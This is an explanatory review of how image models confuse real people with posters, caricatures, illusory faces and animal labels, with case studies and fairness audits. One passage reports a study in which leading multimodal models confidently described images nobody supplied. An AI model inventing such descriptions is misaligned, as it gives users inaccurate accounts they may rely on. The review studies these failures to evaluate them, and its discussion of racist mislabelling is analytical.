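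Some researchers try to remove information about a picture's medium from the embedding. *Domain Invariant Masked Autoencoders for Self-supervised Learning from Multi-domains* (2022) describes a label-free method in which one network encodes a picture's content and separate decoders add the style of each medium. Its embedding mixed paintings, photographs and sketches much more thoroughly than those of an ordinary masked autoencoder or MoCo v3, a contrastive method. A car that used such an embedding would have less of the information needed to tell a picture of a pedestrian from a real one.

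*Detecting People in Cubist Art* (Ginosar, Haas and colleagues, 2014) applied the same standard to people, testing four person detectors on 218 Picasso paintings. All four had learned from photographs in which annotators had marked the people. Eighteen participants drew boxes around the painted figures, and a detector succeeded if its box overlapped the consensus box by at least half. The best detector had an average precision of 0.38, where 1 is perfect. The test counted painted figures as people, so a detector that correctly reported no living person would have scored zero.

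### The same neuron for a photograph, a drawing and a name

Captions are another reason a model may treat a person and a depiction alike. In 2005, neuroscientists reported human neurons that responded to one person, such as the actor Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar units in CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responds to images of Donald Trump, including effigies and caricatures in many media. The researchers labelled about 650 pictures by hand, and more than 90% of those that produced the strongest responses in this unit were related to Trump.

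For comparison, Goh and colleagues examined a unit that detects people in Inception v1, a network trained on ImageNet labels. The unit responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The difference probably comes from CLIP's captions. People write "Spider-Man" under both film stills and comic strips, so matching images with captions trains CLIP to represent both similarly. Goh and colleagues likewise think such abstract features may be a natural result of aligning images with text.

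CLIP can confuse a written word with the thing it names. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. Other units in CLIP respond to particular ways of drawing, rendering or photographing a subject, so the network contains information about both the subject and the medium. Which one matters depends on the user's question. In the lookalike study, searching for a thing's name alone returned real examples in only 23% of the top five results. Shifting the search towards real things raised this to 78%.

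A label-free model has no shared name to connect a photograph with a drawing. This may be why only one of the eight label-free networks that Janini and Cichy tested had face units that responded more to cartoon faces than to objects. Label-free models are less likely than CLIP to confuse a person with a caricature, but they can still connect a photographic poster to a real person by appearance alone.

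### Marking depictions by hand

Developers who need to separate people from depictions of people usually have human annotators mark the difference. In Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs from Google, annotators put boxes around objects and can give a box the attribute "IsDepiction", which means that it contains a drawing or other depiction instead of a physical example. A cartoon of a man is therefore labelled "man" and also marked as a depiction, so developers can include or exclude depictions depending on their purpose.

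Datasets for pedestrian detection often handle the problem differently. In CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, annotators marked figures such as people on posters and mannequins as regions to ignore. When researchers score a detector, detections in those regions count as neither right nor wrong. This avoids penalising a detector over doubtful cases, but a detector that finds a pedestrian in every poster can get the same score as one that finds none.

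In Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), researchers who studied video recordings of self-driving cars wrote that the cars' software counts every human-shaped blob as a pedestrian. They were concerned that the software ignores what people are doing, such as marching in a demonstration or running for a bus. A category that covers everyone with a human outline may also cover a printed picture of an actor.

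Label-free models are trained without any labels marking which images show a depiction of a person rather than a real one. A developer who trained a probe to make this distinction would need labelled examples of posters and mannequins as well as sketches, because a probe that had learned to recognise sketches by their pencil lines would not recognise a glossy poster.

### Recognising a face and checking that someone is there

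Face recognition depends on treating a person and a picture of that person as equivalent. A typical system embeds the face in front of the camera, compares the result with the embeddings of stored photographs and reports a match if they are similar enough. The network usually learns from photographs labelled by identity, so it learns to give all pictures of one person similar embeddings despite changes in lighting, age and camera. A match therefore shows that two images depict the same person, but it does not show that the person is present.

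A more accurate recogniser doesn't solve this, because it will match a poster of someone to that person's passport photograph more reliably. Developers therefore add a separate *liveness check*, which estimates whether the face belongs to a living person in front of the camera. It may use three-dimensional shape, small natural movements, the way skin reflects light or the response to an instruction such as "turn your head". The recogniser can find a match without any of these cues, which need not reveal who the person is.

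A phone can run such a check at arm's length with its owner's cooperation. A street camera films faces from a distance and can't prompt passers-by to turn their heads. It can still use the surroundings, for example by checking that a face belongs to a body crossing the road on foot.

### Two bus advertisements

In Ningbo, a port city in eastern China, cameras identified jaywalkers and a large street screen displayed their pictures. In November 2018 the system displayed Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric. Li reports in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* that the camera had captured her face from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. According to the South China Morning Post, text on the screen stated that she had just broken the law by crossing on a red light. Engadget (2018) adds that the screen showed her government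 ID and the wrong surname.

The traffic police admitted the mistake on the social network Weibo on 21 November and deleted the record. Li reports that the police promised a complete upgrade, while Tang (2018), writing for Caixin Global, reports that they had already upgraded the system. Neither describes what changed. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* took the case as a reason to doubt both the system's accuracy and its liveness detection. The doubt about liveness seems better founded, because the system correctly identified the face as Dong's but lacked an effective check that she was there.

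The other case is harder to verify. In early 2026, newspapers reported that a driverless car had made an emergency stop because its software mistook actors on a bus advertisement for people in the road. The story comes from John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, who spoke at a London press briefing on the day that Waymo, Google's sister company, announced a pilot taxi service in the city. Science Media Centre's page on the briefing, *Driverless taxis coming to London*, does not mention the advertisement.

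DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* credits The Telegraph with the report but doesn't identify the operator or date the incident. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline but later states that McDermid did not name the company. It takes its main quotation from the Daily Mail's account of what McDermid told The Telegraph. In that quotation, McDermid explains that the advertisement was life-size and that "to an AI, it was human beings".

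The best clue to the date is the advertisement, which promoted *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a film released in 2015. Google's self-driving project did not take the name Waymo until December 2016. If the film was new at the time, the vehicle was probably an experimental one from about 2015, whoever operated it. The story is therefore weak evidence about the driverless cars of 2026 and no evidence of a failure by Waymo. B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham's Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* identifies the system in a similar case, which involved an advertisement for an Australian radio presenter.

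Both the Ningbo system and the car treated a picture as a person, but the consequences were very different. For a car, this mistake is less dangerous than missing a real person, though a needless emergency stop is still risky because the driver behind may not react in time. In Ningbo, the false alarm itself did harm by publicly accusing an innocent woman. A system that accuses people should require much stronger evidence that someone is there than a system that brakes for them.

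Neither case is direct evidence about label-free models, because the press reports don't identify the networks, and developers generally train face recognition and pedestrian detection with human labels. But the labels "Dong Mingzhu" and "pedestrian" don't distinguish a person from a photograph of one. Training without them wouldn't add that distinction, so a label-free embedding could well lead to the same errors.

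### What a depth sensor would change

A depth sensor measures the distance to each visible surface, so in principle it could have prevented both errors. The side of a bus is nearly flat, and an actor printed on it is at the same distance as the metal around him. Depth also reveals actual size, which would distinguish a small picture near the camera from an adult farther away. McDermid's actors were life-size, so the system would have had to rely on flatness.

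How well this works depends on distance. A pair of cameras estimates depth by comparing where a point appears in each image. A small error Δ*d* in that comparison, measured in pixels, produces a depth error of about

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{z^2}{fB}\,\Delta d$$

where *z* is the distance, *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* is the gap between the cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a gap of 30 centimetres and an error of a quarter of a pixel, the depth error is about 8 centimetres at 10 metres and 1.3 metres at 40 metres. A standing adult measures roughly 25 centimetres from front to back. At 40 metres, these cameras couldn't distinguish someone leaning against a bus from a picture on its side, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs more than 10 metres to brake. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, is usually accurate to a few centimetres even at 40 metres,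 though fewer of its pulses hit a person who is farther away.

The depth sensor also helps only if the software lets its readings override the camera's. Developers have good reason to be cautious about allowing this, because wrongly dismissing a real person as a poster could be fatal. A car might therefore slow down when the two readings conflict and wait for a closer measurement.

Some errors would remain even with perfect depth measurements. A depth sensor would not have corrected Dong's surname or stopped the Ningbo system from matching a real pedestrian to the wrong record. It would also do little to separate people from statues and mannequins, which have human shape and size. With a live person in a mask, it could show that someone is present but not who. Distinguishing a mannequin from a person standing still takes other evidence, such as body heat, breathing or movement over time.

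## Faces seen in objects

The slots of an electrical outlet can look like two eyes and a mouth. Psychologists use the term *face pareidolia* for seeing a face in an object while knowing that no one is there. Unlike an animal-shaped mug or a statue, the object may resemble a face by accident, and it may share nothing with a person except the arrangement of a few parts. Pareidolia can therefore show whether a model separates the judgment that something looks like a face from the judgment that the face is human, which nearly always go together in ordinary photographs.

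### How people see illusory faces

Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, asked 20 people to rate from 0 to 10 how easily they could see a face in each of 96 photographs. Real faces averaged 9.96, objects with an illusory face 6.27, and matched objects without one 0.70. In other volunteers, illusory faces at first produced brain activity more like that for real faces than the matched objects did. Within about a quarter of a second, the response no longer differed from that for ordinary objects. The response to animal-shaped objects changes in a similar way, but more slowly.

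How people classify illusory faces also depends on the task. Robinson, Stuart and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates reveal separate stages of spontaneous face perception*, gave 338 people the odd-one-out task, and their choices placed illusory faces between real faces and objects. When 22 other people had to press a button for "face" or "object", they mostly chose "object" for the same illusory faces.

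The illusion depends heavily on how the parts are arranged. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024), people rated 34 face-like objects at 7.23 out of 10 on average. After the researchers cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, the average fell to 1.84. People who said they never mentally reassembled the pieces rated the shuffled pictures about as low as ordinary objects.

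After the shuffling, face-selective cells in macaque monkeys kept 37% to 57% of their preference for face-like objects over matched ones, compared with 15% for the human ratings. The parts that served as eyes produced most of the cells' preference, even when shown alone. A cell or artificial unit that responds to illusory faces may therefore be detecting round, dark spots rather than a face.

### The FacesInThings dataset

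In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 photographs of illusory faces into a dataset called FacesInThings. They searched a huge set of captioned web images for phrases such as "accidental faces" and removed pictures of real human or animal faces. Annotators drew a box around each illusory face and recorded, among other things, what kind of being it resembled.

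The annotations may rest largely on one person's impressions. In *AI pareidolia*, an article from MIT CSAIL, where he worked, Hamilton credits much of the dataset to his mother, a retired banker. Villani and Maiello (2026), in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, note that a single rater judged how hard each face was to spot. Seven new observers found the "hard" faces harder to spot than the "easy" ones, which supports those ratings but doesn't test whether other people would agree about which faces look human.

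Hamilton and colleagues used the collection to test RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on photographs in which people had marked human faces. They also trained it further on different kinds of faces. The table shows the average precision of two versions of the detector, where 100% is perfect.

| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
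| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues estimate that training on animal faces closed about half the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. That holds for the ResNet-50 version, but for the MobileNet version it closed less than a third. Because of this improvement, they suggest that human pareidolia may come partly from the need to notice animals.

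They also offer a simple model of why people don't see faces everywhere. Suppose that a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region, and that each kind of feature turns up at random λ times per region on average. A region looks right if it contains exactly one copy of its own feature, which has probability λe<sup>−λ</sup>, and none of the other three, which has probability e<sup>−3λ</sup>. The probability that all four regions look right is

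$$P = \left(\lambda e^{-\lambda}\, e^{-3\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

Predicted pareidolia is zero for a blank image, highest when λ is 1/4, and close to zero in heavy clutter. As predicted, both people and the retrained detectors reported the most faces in noise of medium complexity. So if a model finds a face in a blank image, pareidolia is not the explanation.

### Training that produces a similar response

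In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) asked what kind of training makes a network represent illusory faces somewhat as people do. They trained five networks of the same design on different tasks, all with labels, and tested them on the 96 photographs that Wardle and colleagues used.

The networks trained to sort objects into categories represented illusory faces as partly like real ones. Those trained only to identify individual people hardly did so. Only the network trained on both tasks, with 423 object categories and 1,714 people, relied on the "eyes" when it classified an illusory face as a face.

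The object categories used in training did not include "face", so a network can learn to represent illusory and real faces as similar without that label. It may have learned the resemblance from faces that happened to appear in the object photographs. A model trained without any labels might also learn this, but Gupta and Dobs leave self-supervised networks for future work.

### Which faces models call human

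In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) studied what kind of illusory face a model reports, rather than whether it responds to one. They cropped the marked region from each FacesInThings photograph and had six models sort the crops into five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. Annotators had labelled 1,114 of the 4,522 regions as human-like. The main analysis covers the other 3,408, which the annotators had labelled as animals (1,035), cartoons (700), aliens (335) or something else (1,338).

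Three of the models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, generate text. They received a written question with a short description of each category, such as "a human face". Two versions of CLIP chose the category whose description best fitted the image. The sixth model, a vision transformer (ViT), used no text. It compared each crop's features with the average features of the other crops in each annotated category and chose the nearest category.

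The ViT classified 4.6% of the 3,408 regions as "human", SmolVLM 4.9%, the smaller CLIP 14.9%, the larger CLIP 44.7%, Qwen2-VL 50.7% and LLaVA-1.5 56.1%. RetinaFace detected a face in only 1.1% of all the labelled regions. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because RetinaFace is designed to detect real faces, whereas the six models had to choose from five categories, four of which were kinds of face. "Human" here also means that the face looks human, not that a person is present.

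Even so, LLaVA-1.5 labeled as human 45% of the faces that annotators had seen as animals. Chen and colleagues argue that such models treat a face as human by default, because most faces in captioned photographs belong to people. CLIP's text embeddings fit this explanation. In the larger version of CLIP, "a face" has a cosine similarity of 0.915 to "a human face" and 0.869 to "an animal face".

### Taking the face away

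An answer of "human" might depend on the face-like arrangement, on something else in the photograph or on a habit of giving that answer. Neuroscientists have long dealt with a similar problem by checking whether a brain region responds more to intact faces than to scrambled ones. Chen and colleagues adapted this method, using three controls for each of 400 regions that annotators had read as non-human:

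- a background crop from elsewhere in the same photograph, which keeps the camera and lighting
- a scrambled version, cut into an 8-by-8 grid and shuffled, which keeps the colours and fine texture
- a plain patch of the region's average colour, which keeps nothing else

They subtracted the rate of "human" answers on each control from the rate on the intact regions. A positive difference means the model gives this answer more often when the face-like arrangement is present. The table shows the rates themselves, with rates for photographs of real faces for comparison.

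| Model | Face-like region | Background | Scrambled | Plain colour | Real face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 93.0% |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% | 70.6% |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% | not tested |
| ViT | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% | not tested |

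LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" less often once the face was gone. Qwen2-VL called every plain patch human. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of these patches, it described a person each time, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description when they supplied no image.

Low rates can be equally misleading because they can hide differences between models. SmolVLM and the ViT both rarely called an illusory face human. When SmolVLM answered "human", the crop nearly always contained the face-like arrangement, whereas the ViT gave that answer slightly more often for backgrounds and scrambled regions than for the illusory faces.

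The practical value of an answer depends on these control rates. Suppose that one crop in 100 shows a real face and the rest resemble the background crops. If a model answers "human" for a share *h* of real faces and a share *b* of backgrounds, the probability that a crop it calls human contains a real face is

$$\frac{0.01\,h}{0.01\,h + 0.99\,b}$$

If 1% of images show a human, an image that SmolVLM calls human has about a 79% chance of showing one. This figure is imprecise because it rests on a single error among 400 backgrounds. The chance is 8% for LLaVA-1.5 and 2% for Qwen2-VL, which is barely better than the 1% expected without the model. Qwen2-VL recognised every real face in the test, so a test using only photographs of people would have missed the problem.

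These models are small, and several date from 2024 or earlier, but newer and larger ones can also describe things that aren't there. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports a Stanford University study in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed descriptions of images that nobody had supplied, so the blank control is worth running on current models too.

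### Changing the words

Chen and colleagues then changed the category descriptions while using the same images. One version gave only the five category names. The version used for the results above described each category as a kind of face. Another added that the crop might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns.

| Wording | LLaVA-1.5, region | LLaVA-1.5, plain colour | Qwen2-VL, region | Qwen2-VL, plain colour | SmolVLM, region | SmolVLM, plain colour |
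|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11.0% | 12.0% | 8.8% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Kinds of face | 59.0% | 0% | 51.2% | 100% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Hint of a face-like pattern | 96.2% | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 6.0% | 0% |

When given only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 called illusory faces human about as often as plain patches. When the categories were described as faces, it called the illusory faces human much more often than the patches, but adding the hint removed this difference. A wider category can reasonably include more face-like objects, but widening can't explain why a plain grey patch should count as human.

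CLIP's results depended on the wording of the "other" category. CLIP always picks the best-fitting description, however poor the fit, and "none of the above" describes nothing an image could resemble. The smaller version put only 0.5% of scrambled regions in that category. The share rose to 62% when Chen and colleagues used four descriptions per category, including "a random object without any face". With these descriptions, both versions of CLIP classified intact regions as human more often than they did any of the three controls.

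The improved descriptions only partly fixed the problem. Chen and colleagues also scrambled the regions without leaving tile edges, by randomising the positions of the light and dark waves that make up each picture. Even with the improved descriptions, the larger CLIP classified 58% of these scrambled images as human, compared with 35.5% of the intact regions.

People are suggestible in this way too. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people who expected to see faces or letters reported them in about a third of images of pure noise. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions and controls. The FacesInThings annotations can't provide this comparison because the annotators knew they were labelling illusory faces.

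A model's label is evidence of where it draws a boundary only if researchers also know how it labels the controls and how much the prompt's wording matters. LLaVA-1.5 could appear to have a broad category of "human", a narrow one or none at all, depending on which row of the table someone reported. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results for matched controls, including a blank one, and treating the wording as part of the experiment.

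### The missing test of label-free models

The ViT is the only one of the six models that works without language, but it still depends on labels. It learned from ImageNet's labels, and Chen and colleagues used its scores for ImageNet's categories as features. They also used the annotators' labels to build the averages that it compared each crop with.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the ViT's low rate of "human" classifications supports their view that language makes models treat faces as human. This evidence is weak because the ViT was tested on a different question. Its "human" category was an average of illusory faces that annotators had read as human-like, not of real human faces. The ViT also put few crops of any kind in that category, including only 16% of those the annotators had put there.

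No one seems to have run the full test on a label-free model. The closest experiment is *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning* (Janini and Cichy, 2025), which examined the face-selective units of a network trained with SimCLR. Those units, like the face area of the human brain, responded more to objects that look like faces than to other objects. So a network can develop some sensitivity to illusory faces without labels or captions. But Janini and Cichy don't report testing scrambled or blank versions of the face-like objects, so the units, like the macaque cells, may have responded to eye-like parts regardless of their arrangement. The experiment also didn't test whether the network as a whole places illusory faces nearer to human faces than to animal faces.

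A scrambled control could plausibly give either result. SimCLR's random crops often separate an "eye" from a "mouth", which could train a network to rely on parts. DINOv2 is good at distinguishing pictures that contain the same patches in different arrangements, so scrambling might affect it more.

Lin and colleagues gave three label-free models, DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, images of random noise and measured how much of the response to each patch stayed the same whatever the noise was. The share was 22% for DINO, 76% for DINOv2 and 95% for DINOv3, so much of the content of the newer models' patch features for such images comes from the model, not the image. The researchers traced the effect to the masked-patch part of the newer models' training. They use the term "pareidolia", but not for seeing faces. Anyone looking for illusory faces in these patch features would need a blank or noise control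 to avoid mistaking this fixed pattern for a response to the picture.

The test by Chen and colleagues would need only small changes to work on a label-free model. A researcher could embed each illusory face and its three controls, then check how often their nearest neighbours in a reference collection are real human faces. The collection would also need animal faces, cartoons and ordinary objects. This version would have no written question, but the choice of reference pictures would influence the results much as a question's wording does. If the only faces in the collection were human, an outlet that looks like a dog could match no other kind of face.

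## Human beings labelled as animals

Classifying a person as something other than human is an insult, whereas mistaking an electrical outlet for a person rarely hurts anyone. The insult is much worse when it repeats one that people already use. Racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, so labelling a Black man "gorilla" is far more harmful than labelling him "goldfish".

### Google Photos

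Google released its Photos app in May 2015, with a feature that labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, promised to fix the problem and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

The block was still there eight years later, as The New York Times (2023) reported in *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas*. Reporters searched a collection of 44 pictures. Google's app found cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's photo app also missed most primates. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group,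 had supported removing the label at least for a while, because people seldom need to find a gorilla.

Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as still in place nearly a decade after the incident. Google has since added a search feature that uses its Gemini models (McHugh-Johnson, 2026, *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos*). It is unclear whether the block applies to this feature.

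Blocking a label does not change the underlying representation. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a picture, it gave no name but returned photographs of other gorillas, so the system could evidently still group gorillas together. Blocking the name would also not stop such a search from matching a person's photograph with an ape's.

Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it. According to a person familiar with the incident, Google later found in testing that its Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals, and fixed the fault before release. If the former employees are right, the choice of training photographs caused the original error, and a label-free model trained on the same photographs might have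 developed the same weakness.

### The same pictures with and without labels

Goyal and colleagues trained a model called SEER on random Instagram pictures without labels, and concluded that this kind of training makes models fairer and less harmful. One of their audits measured how often models give people non-human labels, using 2,982 face images from videos of paid adult participants. Each model produced its five most likely labels for a face. The researchers counted the face as mislabelled if any of the five had a confidence of at least 10% and was on a list of 18 names, including "gorilla", "ape", "dog" and "slug".

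The table shows the percentage of faces that received a non-human label.

| Model | First trained on | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet, with labels | 2.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| SwAV | ImageNet, no labels | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SEER, smaller version | A billion Instagram pictures, no labels | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
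| SEER, ten billion parameters | A billion Instagram pictures, no labels | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first two networks have the same design and learned from the same pictures, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of labels. The supervised network, unlike SwAV, had to give every picture one of ImageNet's labels. Many of those labels are for animals and hardly any are for people, so few suit a picture of a face. This may have caused the supervised network's errors.

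However, the audit doesn't directly measure the categories that SwAV and SEER formed without labels. Those models can't output the word "gorilla" or "face", so Goyal and colleagues first fine-tuned every weight in all the models on labelled pictures from a larger version of ImageNet. The results therefore show how well each kind of training prepares a network to learn human categories, which matters to developers because they often fine-tune models this way. But a label-free network could have placed some faces close to apes before fine-tuning separated them, and the audit would not have detected this.

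The audit is also too small to show that an error is rare enough for a popular photo app. The four groups average about 740 pictures, so a rate of 0.1% means a single picture. If a model made no errors on 740 independent pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence, or 4,000 errors in a million pictures. The uncertainty is larger than this because many participants appear twice. The published rates also combine all 18 names, so they don't show how often a model made the specific error that Google Photos made.

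### Women, men and beards

A model can avoid giving someone an animal label and still fail to recognise them as human. Goyal and colleagues also counted how often each model gave the label "face" or "people". The largest SEER model gave one of these labels for 93.0% of darker-skinned women and 87.3% of lighter-skinned women, but for only 57.2% of darker-skinned men and 59.8% of lighter-skinned men. The supervised network did worse for every group, with rates between 17.5% and 37.4%.

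Goyal and colleagues suggest that SEER favours women because more of its Instagram pictures show them. Another likely reason is that the audit put the labels "beard", "makeup" and "khimar" (a kind of headscarf) in a separate category, "possibly human". SEER gave one of these labels to 72.6% of darker-skinned men and 65.1% of lighter-skinned men, compared with 20.2% and 27.9% of women. The confidences for all labels add up to 100%, so if "beard" gets 95%, "face" can get at most 5%, which is below the 10% cutoff. The audit therefore counts a man labelled only "beard" as a failure to recognise a human, even though that label hardly suggests that the model mistook him for something else.

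### People in ordinary scenes

A companion study, *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022), repeated the test on the same faces, added 43,523 pictures of people cropped from everyday scenes, and got less favourable results. It also tested a model trained to predict the hashtags on billions of Instagram pictures, which is a form of training with labels.

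On the faces, the label-free models again gave the fewest harmful labels (the animal names and "prison"). In the everyday scenes, the label-free model trained on ImageNet still did best, but the supervised ImageNet model came second. The models trained on Instagram, with or without hashtags, were among the worst, mostly because they gave so many non-human labels. When the researchers divided people by apparent age, the label-free Instagram model had the highest rate of harmful labels. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues infer that, for these scenes, the training pictures may matter more than the training method.

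Some of those labels may have been correct, since people in everyday scenes often appear with animals. The researchers counted "dog" and "cat" separately for this reason, but they still counted "animal" as harmful, which could describe a pet in someone's arms. The rates alone do not show how many of the labels were correct.

The advantage of label-free training also depended on network size. With a small ResNet-50, the supervised model compared much better with the label-free one, and larger supervised networks tended to produce more harmful labels than smaller ones. The study tested only one trained copy of each model, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. According to the study's summary, label-free training had the lowest rate of harmful labels, which is true of the ImageNet version in both sets of pictures but not of the Instagram version.

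### Searching the embeddings directly

Both studies included a nearest-neighbour test, which needs no fine-tuning. For each face in the audit, the researchers searched 24,108 other faces for those with the most similar embeddings, then checked whether the matches were of the same gender. The test doesn't involve animals, but it shows whether a model represents some people less well than others.

Goyal and colleagues report how often a face's closest match had the same gender. For darker-skinned women, the figure was 58.2% with the supervised network and 50.3% with SwAV, which was trained on the same pictures without labels. About 48% of the faces in the collection were women's, so SwAV's matches were barely better than random choice. For men, the closest match was also a man more than 90% of the time with both networks. Removing the labels therefore didn't remove the disparity and may have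 increased it.

The largest SEER model raised the figure for darker-skinned women to 90.3%. The amount of data seems to explain much of the improvement. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues trained a smaller label-free network on different numbers of Instagram pictures. With a million pictures, it did about as well as one trained on ImageNet, which contains a similar number. Results were much better with 32 million pictures and changed little between 32 million and a billion. This fits the former Google employees' explanation, since a larger random collection will usually contain more pictures of every group.

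### CLIP and the word "child"

The best-known audit of this boundary tested CLIP, which learned from captions. Radford and colleagues used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age. CLIP had to assign each face to one of 21 categories: 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human categories ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

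CLIP put 4.9% of the faces in a non-human category. The rate was highest for Black people. Rates for the crime-related categories followed a different pattern.

| FairFace category | Non-human | Crime-related |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

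CLIP also put 14% of people aged 20 or under in a non-human category and about 18% in a crime-related one. Radford and colleagues then added a "child" category and ran the test again. The next table combines the non-human and crime-related categories, as they did when reporting the results.

| Age | Original categories | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
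| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the word "child" gave CLIP a better-fitting description without changing the model or its embeddings of the pictures. Suppose a picture of a girl has a similarity of 0.21 to the description of a White woman, 0.22 to "animal" and 0.26 to "child". Without "child" as an option, CLIP labels her an animal. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Evaluating CLIP* that people who build such classifiers need to learn how to design categories, since CLIP lets anyone invent a set and always returns an answer.

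The missing word does not easily explain the racial gap. The list described Black men and women just as it described East Asian men and women, yet CLIP put 14.4% of images of Black people in a non-human category and no images of East Asian people. Radford and colleagues did not report whether adding "child" narrowed this gap. For adults, the combined rates fell by only about a percentage point or less.

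These figures may understate how well the image embeddings separated people from animals. In another test on FairFace, zero-shot CLIP put only 58.3% of White faces in the right racial category, while a linear probe on CLIP's features got 93.4% right. The features contained the distinction, but the descriptions evidently matched the pictures poorly. A probe trained on people and apes could show whether the same is true of the distinction between humans and animals.

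CLIP's 4.9% isn't comparable with the rates for SEER, because CLIP had to choose one of 21 categories even when its confidence was low, whereas the SEER audit ignored labels below 10% confidence. The CLIP result also doesn't show whether the association between Black people and apes came from the captions or the pictures, so a model trained without labels might not have it.

### Associations in unlabelled pictures

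Pictures alone can teach a model some human prejudices. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how readily people associate one group with one idea, such as flowers with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones. They replaced people's reaction times with similarities between embeddings. For a picture *w* and two sets of pictures *A* and *B*, the association is

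$$s(w) = \underset{a\in A}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b\in B}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

The size of the bias between two groups *X* and *Y* is the difference in their average associations, divided by the standard deviation over both groups together:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\, s(x) - \mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\, s(y)}{\mathrm{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

For example, suppose *A* is tools and *B* is weapons. If White faces are closer to the tools than to the weapons by 0.05 on average, Black faces are closer to the weapons by 0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.08, then *d* is 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is a large effect.

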